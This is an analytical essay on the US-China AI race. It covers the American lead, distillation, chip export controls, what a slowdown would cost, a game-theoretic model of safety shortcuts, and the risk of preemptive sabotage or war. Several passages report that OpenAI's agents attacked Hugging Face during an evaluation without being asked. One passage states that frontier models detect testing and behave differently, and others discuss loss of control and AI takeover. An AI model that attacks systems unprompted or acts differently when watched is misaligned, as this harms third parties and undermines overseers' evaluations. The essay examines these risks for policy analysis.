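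But the follower still reaches any given level six months after the leader. To turn the 64-fold gap into permanent power, the leader would have to use it within those six months to stop the follower or pull ahead for good. The most plausible method is a cyberattack on the follower's data centres, because software can act that fast. Building a missile shield or a robot army in that time would take a revolution in manufacturing as well as in research. The self-improvement might also slow sooner than its advocates expect, since AI researchers need chips and electricity for their experiments, and those take time to produce.

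If AI self-improvement took off, America would have the advantage for now because it has more computing power. Anthropic argues that a country with more computing power can run more experiments, discover better methods and so widen its lead. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Self-improvement would make a Chinese lead most dangerous, but it would also make that lead harder for China to gain unless the country finds a way round its shortage of chips.

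### How powerful, and how soon

The objections from Bauschard, Fearon and Ding are convincing if AI develops roughly like earlier technologies, only faster, but much less so if superintelligence arrives within a few years and can do most of what Aschenbrenner imagines. Amadori and colleagues sort published views into three doctrines and show how much of the expert dispute depends on how quickly AI advances and how powerful it becomes.

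People who hold the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon and think its owner will control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who hold the extinction doctrine agree that it will arrive soon and be that powerful, but expect humanity to lose control of it and probably die out. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that people do, with large benefits and serious harms, while countries go on competing much as before and none rules the rest. Most of them expect slower progress than the other two groups do.

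Only the dominance doctrine supports the rival-first claim in its strongest form. It requires AI to be powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, to improve too fast for others to catch up, and to still obey the government that owns it. If AI is less powerful or improves more slowly, other countries would have time to copy it or develop countermeasures, and a Chinese lead would be a serious but ordinary problem. If it is that powerful but nobody can control it, it would be no more useful to Chinese leaders than to anyone else, and a system built in California would put Americans in the same danger. Bauschard finds this tension in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI in general may escape human control but describes Chinese AI as faithfully serving the Communist Party. Amodei does say that Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are careful to prevent, so he could answer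 that he fears both outcomes, but the two fears call for different policies.

The four authors who drew up these categories have a stake in the debate. Two work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work for the AI company Conjecture. They also admit that many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine, and they quote Amodei in support of all three. An expert who is unsure may sensibly give each doctrine some weight, and even a small chance of permanent domination by another state could matter a lot to a government weighing the dangers.

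But under the dominance doctrine, winning might not protect the winner's own citizens. Amadori and colleagues point out that anyone who controlled a superintelligence could use it against their own government. An engineer might hide a back door in the system, for example, or its official owners might stop obeying courts and elections that could no longer restrain them. Amadori and colleagues think democracies would be especially vulnerable, because democracy depends on nobody having that much power.

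## Would slowing down at home hand the lead to the rival?

The first premise of the rival-first argument is that a country would lose its lead if it slowed its own AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts a limited version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He didn't propose halting training, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within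 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its competitors decide. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. China matters most at the second step, because American companies would slow down while Chinese companies carried on.

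Amodei, quoted by Qian, wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". If US companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He therefore wants to widen the lead as well as use it to slow down. Kumari (2026) writes in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with better protection against theft, could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

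If Amodei is right, American developers could slow down briefly without losing their lead, but not for long. How much time they would have depends on the size of the lead and on how fast Chinese developers would advance in the meantime.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The most quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines models' scores on many tests into a single index. It compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

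The scores behind this average are imprecise. In December 2025 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 145, but the plausible range for the DeepSeek model was 141 to 147, nearly as wide as the gap between the two models. Companies also release models every few months, so the measured gap fluctuates even if progress is smooth.

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes this gap from the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level, which depends on their future chips, talent and access to American work. The effect of a slowdown depends on this second gap.

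American companies may be further ahead than their public releases suggest. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the most detailed analysis of pacing and the lead. According to the analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, its author adds about two months to their own estimate of the lead.

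Other estimates from 2026 differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. NDTV reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, but anyone planning a slowdown should allow for it being several months shorter or longer.

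### What keeps China behind, and what keeps it close

The United States leads mainly because its companies have more computing power, or compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American AI companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have improved with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

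China lacks compute mainly because it lacks good chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and American rules have banned exports of it since December 2024. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks.

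Even so, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that were just weak enough to escape the export rules. Smugglers bring in others. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on its chips with those of an invented brand. The biggest source is renting, because the rules against selling the best chips to Chinese companies did not stop those companies from using them in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

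If China lost all its American chips, it would have a third of its compute left. At a little over three months per doubling of compute, the loss would add about five months to the American lead. No export rule could achieve all of this, because many of the chips are already in China, but enforcement does have an effect. After Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In late 2026 the American government also tightened its rules on renting chips, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its models as a result.

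If compute alone determined progress, China would be 13 months behind instead of seven. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months. That is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. This is expensive. Distillation instead trains a model on another model's output, which the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares to learning the same skills from a tutor. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected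 more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The 6.5 months is still the weakest of these numbers. IFP based it on a small amount of evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments, and getting there meant extrapolating a long way, from a small model on one test to a frontier model on every task. The result matches Epoch AI's gap almost exactly (13 minus 6.5 is 6.5), but IFP could see that gap when it made its estimate, so the match is not strong confirmation. Saif Khan, who told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, has also worked on AI policy with IFP, so his estimate may not be independent.

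Distillation is also just one way to benefit from the leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A follower can buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, hear about new methods from researchers, or steal secrets. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

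### What would a year at half speed cost?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the most important question for pacing is what the gap would look like if America slowed down. They separate the capabilities China could develop by itself from those it gets from American chips, models, data and ideas. An American slowdown would reduce the supply of the second kind without affecting the first.

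A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose the leader is L months ahead. For T months it moves at a fraction s of its former speed, while the follower moves at a fraction q of that same speed. The leader makes sT months of progress and the follower makes qT, so the lead becomes:

new lead = L + T(s − q)

If America has a seven-month lead and runs at half speed for a year, the result depends on what happens to China's speed.

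| China's speed (q) | American lead after 12 months | When the lead runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (China speeds up) | −2 months | after about 9 months |
| 1 (no change) | 1 month | after 14 months |
| 0.75 (China has less to copy) | 4 months | after 28 months |
| 0.5 (China slows as much as America) | 7 months | never |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured q, but estimates of the gap suggest a plausible range. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their present speed, the Chinese companies would draw level in seven months. If they could learn nothing more from American work, they would take about 13 months on their own, averaging roughly half their present speed. A partial slowdown would leave them something new to copy, so q would probably be between 0.5 and 1 if China's supply of chips kept growing as before and its government did nothing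 new.

This range matters a lot for Amodei's plan. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes badly wrong. If China kept its present speed, America could delay those capabilities by at most seven months before losing its lead. If China slowed to three-quarters of its present speed, America could run at half speed for 28 months before losing its lead, a delay of 14 months. So without a deal with China, America could get Amodei's year or two and keep its lead only if slowing American companies also slowed Chinese ones, or if the lead grew first.

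### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways governments could slow AI. One is to limit what goes into making models, for example by capping companies' compute or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. The other is to let companies keep building models but make them test new ones for longer before release.

Limits on inputs slow the technology itself, so they reduce the lead, though perhaps by less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling of their advantage, a one-time loss of a little over three months. A law that stopped their compute from growing while China's grew would shrink the lead further every month. The chips American companies gave up would also go somewhere else, and if Chinese companies could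 rent them, the policy would speed up China as well as slow down the United States. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would take away a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Delaying releases could leave the real lead unchanged or increase it. If Chinese companies gain about six months from following American models, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have nothing new to copy in the meantime. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) recommends a similar delay for military reasons, with the Pentagon getting exclusive access to breakthrough models for a time before the public can use them.

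Delaying the release of new models would give software makers time to repair flaws, and workers and schools a little longer to adjust. But it would do nothing about dangers inside the companies. A later release date wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an evaluation, for example. Customers might also turn to Chinese models. Kumari cites figures from the measurement firm Larridin suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. If American companies held their models back for longer than their lead over Chinese companies, and the Chinese companies did not slow down, the best AI that anyone could buy or download would be Chinese.

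American companies are also trying to stop distillation without delaying anything, by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, but it expects them to find ways round the measures. Hindustan Times reports that the measures could cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign servers. Some of these resellers sell the conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning is also less effective in programming, where customers can see the code the model writes and each action it takes. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in programming, the skill AI needs to help build its successor.

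If these defences worked, the lead would eventually grow towards 13 months, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do little to slow China. America would still be better off. If it started 13 months ahead and ran at half speed for a year while China ran at full speed, its lead would be seven months, compared with four in the case where China copies and slows to three-quarters speed.

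### What safety rules cost

Much of what governments have proposed would slow AI far less than this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report serious problems and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He estimated that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training one of the next models could cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost of compliance to about 1% of the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. By his estimate, this would reduce America's compute advantage over China from ten times to about 9.8 times.

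A 2% increase in costs would shorten the lead by about three days, using IFP's conversion from compute to time. If Alexander's 2% estimate were five times too low, the lead would still shrink by only two weeks. The conversion is uncertain, since Alexander thought a tenfold compute advantage was worth one to two years, while IFP's figures put it at about 11 months. With his figure, the losses would be up to about twice as large but still small.

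Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites an IFP projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Nvidia were allowed to sell advanced chips to China. A fall from ten times to twice would eventually shorten America's lead by more than seven months, if it lasted. Yet David Sacks, who said that "every month counts" when he was the White House's AI adviser, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. A government that permits those sales is being inconsistent if it rejects safety tests on the grounds that they would help China.

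Alexander adds that some safety rules might increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and those protections keep out spies as well as criminals. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

His estimate covers testing and disclosure, but not Amodei's pacing or rules on how ordinary organisations use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess their systems every year for discrimination and let people appeal against decisions. Alexander thinks such rules could discourage many small organisations from using AI at all, which would help China because it hopes to win by using AI widely. Some rules that protect people at home may therefore reduce the lead in models only slightly but reduce the lead in adoption more.

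### How the lead could disappear faster

Chinese companies made real advances in 2026. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, published in September, describes two models that seemed to come close to the American frontier, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 a few weeks before the article. The maker of GLM-5.3 reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the result, and Mythos did better on other measures. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index of AI capability and the best American model scored 65, as Tom's Hardware reported, although a recent change in the index's method had slightly hurt Chinese models.

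Better algorithms could matter more than any one model. DeepSeek and others have found ways to get more from each chip, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for an American government commission, argues that publishing models openly helps China stay near the frontier despite its shortage of compute. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and wide use leads to further improvement. An American slowdown would not stop that process. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to find fewer improvements, and that Chinese discoveries spread to America too. That is probably right on average, but one large breakthrough could matter more than the average.

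America's lead could also be smaller than the yearly average. If it were only four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded, and America moved at half speed for a year while China kept its current pace, America would end up two months behind.

China could also have a project that outsiders don't know about. Epoch AI can only compare models that people can test, so a secret military model would not appear in its data. But such a project would still need chips. According to Hindustan Times, America's biggest technology companies each have a greater number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. Even if the Chinese government secretly pooled its companies' chips, the project would have less compute than one of these American companies. That makes a hidden Chinese lead unlikely now, but it would become more likely if America slowed down for two years and chips leaked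 to China during that time.

Self-improving AI is the best reason to take the top row of the table seriously. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up AI research, America would give up the fastest method available by limiting automated research, while Chinese companies would remain free to use it. Once their models were good enough at programming, China's speed could rise above 1, and a lead of seven months would run out within a year. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that self-improvement would accelerate for long, because it would run short of hardware and electricity. They warn that China might have the advantage in electricity. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but argues that it is of little use without advanced chips. He adds that China's shortage of chips would outlast a short slowdown.

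Restarting might also be hard. A company that has kept its chips and research teams can return to full speed within weeks, but one that has cancelled data centres may need years to build them. A legislature could also leave a limit in force after the reason for it had gone. The difficulty depends on how a government slows AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes setting a danger threshold for automated research and, if companies cross it, encouraging them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. Companies would keep their chips and researchers, so they could reverse the shift quickly. A government could also end the slowdown when the measured lead fell to, say, four months, but it would be relying on a measurement that could be wrong by several months.

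### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that competition in AI is not a race, because it has no finish line unless one country permanently disables the other. They also argue that the leader helps the follower by moving faster. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model to reason through problems at length, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. If they are right, a leader that slows down should help its follower less.

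Relying on this is risky because a follower that learns from the leader can pull ahead, as one of their own examples shows. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small company, used it to overtake Google. They also concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines for decades, because those depend on factories and practical experience that outsiders cannot easily copy.

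The Chinese government emphasizes putting AI to use, as Chan, an expert witness, also told a congressional committee in April 2026. This gives some support to the view that it is not in a sprint. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. A government that expected a contest lasting decades might well make that choice, whereas one that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have taken the chips.

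Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it builds up its own chip industry, and hopes to gain more by putting AI into robots, drones and factories. He infers that its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about being second.

Some heads of Chinese companies, including those who say they want to build AGI, are more ambitious than their government. They want to overtake American companies and see dependence on America as an obstacle. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would make surpassing the leader difficult. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House,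 so his motives are uncertain. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it kept imitating.

A source in the same article said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. This suggests that Chinese aims follow American successes, so a visible American effort to build superintelligence could persuade Beijing to start its own.

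The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, while the state mostly wants widespread use and independence from foreign suppliers. This doesn't guarantee that China would stay behind. Overtaking America looks unrealistic while America has 16 times the compute, but if a slowdown brought that goal within reach, the Chinese government might start trying.

Much would depend on how Chinese officials saw the slowdown. In July 2026 they told the Americans that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. They have a point. Developers routinely distil their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling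 its models (CNAS, 2026). That doesn't excuse the use of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Amodei's plan would slow American companies while cutting China off from more American chips and models. A Chinese official who already thinks America uses its lead to hold China back would see this as an attempt to make the lead permanent, and would have little reason to slow down in return.

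## Does racing make the dangers worse?

The last premise of the rival-first argument is that moving fast does not itself cause the rival's victory, or something worse. But a government in a hurry may skip the safeguards that keep AI under control. Its haste may also make the rival speed up, or frighten it into attacking. And the faster AI spreads, the less time workers, courts and public services at home have to adjust.

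### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the temptation to cut corners on safety when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

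A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. Someone who holds the strongest form of the rival-first claim has an e close to 1.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, a little algebra shows how careful the winner can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what a rival's success is worth to it. The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

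s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A more careful leader would lose the race, so the most safety it can afford is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Subtracting that safety level from 1 gives the risk of disaster:

| Lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
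| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

If the technology is unchanged and the lead stays at 0.3, doubling enmity raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. The fear that a rival state will get there first can therefore make a disaster more likely, whether or not the fear is justified.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the algebra above uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. So while America leads, its caution depends on how much China fears an American victory. In this model, Karp's fear of China would make American AI more dangerous mainly by convincing Chinese leaders that they have as much to fear from America.

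In the model, the lead (Δ) is the leader's advantage in time divided by all the time a team could save by dropping every precaution. A seven-month lead would be a Δ of about 0.3 if dropping every precaution saved two years, but well above 1 if it saved only a few weeks, in which case the leader could take every precaution and still finish first. Scott Alexander's estimate implies that current safety laws shorten America's lead by only days, so there is plenty of room for rules of that kind. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, and the model's results are gloomy only if it takes much longer than the lead.

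More competitors make the danger worse. If teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This knowledge also adds to the danger. If the two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the risk would fall to 50%, because neither could tell that a small cut in safety would be enough to win. Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models may therefore do some harm. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy has a drawback too, since it makes trust and agreements harder.

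The paper notes that its model leaves out how real teams have uncertain information, dislike some rivals more than others and adjust their plans as they go. The model's teams also cannot negotiate, inspect one another, copy the leader or sabotage it. Only first place counts, every precaution slows a team down, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as customers who want AI that follows instructions. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do. In the model, a team in a close race would not do this if it took any time. The percentages therefore mean little by themselves. The more reliable lesson is that fear of the other side and a narrow lead both push people to take risks.

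### Three ways a race could go wrong

The model includes one kind of disaster, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three: the rival might win anyway, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI.

If America's racing goaded China into racing too, as Rendall and colleagues fear, it could help China win. Suppose the two countries are moving at the same pace, then America speeds up by a quarter and China responds by speeding up by half. America's seven-month lead would be gone in 28 months. China is unlikely to respond so strongly while it is short of chips, so this risk is small for now.

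Racing makes loss of control more likely mainly because it leaves less time for alignment work and testing. Engineers can't yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals they intend (the alignment problem). Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so a short round of tests before release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to draw money away from safety research and encourage secrecy. Secrecy would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to learn from each other's mistakes.

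The danger also grows with the number of developers, because one careless developer can harm everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to run. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41%.

No one has measured how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which shows that control can fail, but not that haste was the cause. Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. If racing doubled a 1% risk, it would add one percentage point, which many people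 might accept to keep a rival from dominating them, but few would accept the 20 points added by doubling a 20% risk.

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the alignment problem. In 2024 he recommended that America race for a healthy lead, so that it could later give up part of that lead to work on safety. The model partly supports him, since a leader that is far enough ahead doesn't need to cut corners. But a lead improves safety only if the leader slows down at the right moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that America would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

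### Why a rival might strike first

A race could cause a war by accident. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. States that were falling behind might let computers launch their nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles and planes, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its command systems.

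A rival could also attack on purpose, even if it hated war and judged the situation correctly. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise to behave well, but once it has the power, nobody can hold it to the promise. Its rival may therefore attack now to avoid a worse outcome later.

A simple calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose peace today is worth 50 points to China, and China would be left with 5 if America gained overwhelming power and used it. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth 50 − 45p. The table compares waiting with three alternatives. The values for the alternatives are invented, and include the chance that each one fails or leads to retaliation.

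| China's option | Value to China | Better than waiting if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of American AI projects | 45 | 11% |
| A limited strike on data centres | 30 | 44% |
| A war that could turn nuclear | 10 | 89% |

Different numbers would change the thresholds but probably not their order. A rival would turn to hacking and sabotage long before it fired missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that rivals would try to stop a country from monopolising superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt led the 2021 commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang advertised that America "Must Win the AI War". All three want America to compete in AI, but they warn against attempting a monopoly. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded, because they would be in danger along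 with everyone else if the country lost control of its AI, and at that country's mercy if it kept control.

A rival state could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run. Such damage would be hard to detect, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. If sabotage failed, the rival could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, the building itself. Burying data centres would be very expensive, make construction take three to five times as long, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

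Hendrycks and colleagues expect these threats to produce a stalemate in which no government tries for a monopoly, because each expects its rivals to wreck the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they recommend that governments agree on what each kind of attack would lead to, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

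Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would act. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a determined programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. In support of these doubts, they cite work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash for RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". But they don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also escalate more easily during a race.

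If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, war is less likely, but any state is also less likely to win the race, because rivals would disable a project that came close to a monopoly. If the critics are right, racing is less likely to provoke an attack, but there is less to stop a reckless government from losing control of its AI. For racing to be a good strategy, rivals would have to be too weak or too cautious to interfere, and American developers would have to be careful without outside pressure.

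### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. It argues that anyone who believes both should want to avoid a race.

If both assumptions hold, China has good reason to attack an American project before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America might avoid provoking an attack, each with a problem. If China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, it wouldn't be racing, and America wouldn't need to race either. America might hide its project, but the project would need so much electricity and so many chips and researchers that China would probably notice. If China held back because it expected to win, the race would be very close, and America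 would have no time to spare for safety.

The last case creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A lead wide enough to leave time for caution is also wide enough to frighten the rival, and narrowing the lead reduces that time. To reduce both dangers, the leader has to be far ahead and also convince its rival that it has little to fear.

The assumptions behind racing make loss of control more dangerous. If an AI could defeat every army in the world, no army could stop it once its developers lost control. It would probably also be harder to control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, and safety researchers would have to keep pace with that improvement.

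A race would also increase the risk that the people in charge of a superintelligence turn it against their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman expect a government in a race to build the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, fear that even without a secret project, competition will push institutions to hand decisions to AI until few people are left who could take over in a crisis. A government can build better models faster without automating its public services at the same speed, but it will be tempted to do both if it regards adoption as part of the race.

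Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance. It is much weaker against someone who wants America to stay somewhat ahead in chips, drones and business software, because that goal requires neither superintelligence nor lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

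### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell of GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ask how America could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They propose reassuring China for America's own sake, because a war would be terrible for America even if it won.

Promises alone would not be enough. A promise that America has good reason to keep today may mean little once America is far stronger than everyone else. Voters can also replace its leaders, and great power can change what those leaders want.

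Countries sometimes make sacrifices to show good faith, but that works badly here. An aggressive America would be at least as willing to make them as a peaceful one, because it would gain more from avoiding an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. Staking its reputation on a promise would work a little better. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world could ignore what others thought of it.

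Patell and Guest find more promise in penalties that apply only if America breaks its word. For example, America could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked a rival. But politicians would resist sending away enough chips to matter, and an extremely powerful America might be able to take them back by force.

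America could take some smaller steps soon. Officials could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger say in any decision to strike first. Patell and Guest think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might help. Some could backfire, because China might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that America was about to build them.

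Small steps could still matter, because China can't be sure that America would use AI to overpower it. In the earlier table, p is the chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, that America will get that power, and that America would use it against China. If China thinks each of these is 80% likely, p is 51%, and a limited strike looks better than waiting. If American restraint lowered the third probability to 60%, p would fall to 38% and waiting would look better. Covert sabotage would still be tempting, so reassurance might prevent missile strikes without preventing much hacking.

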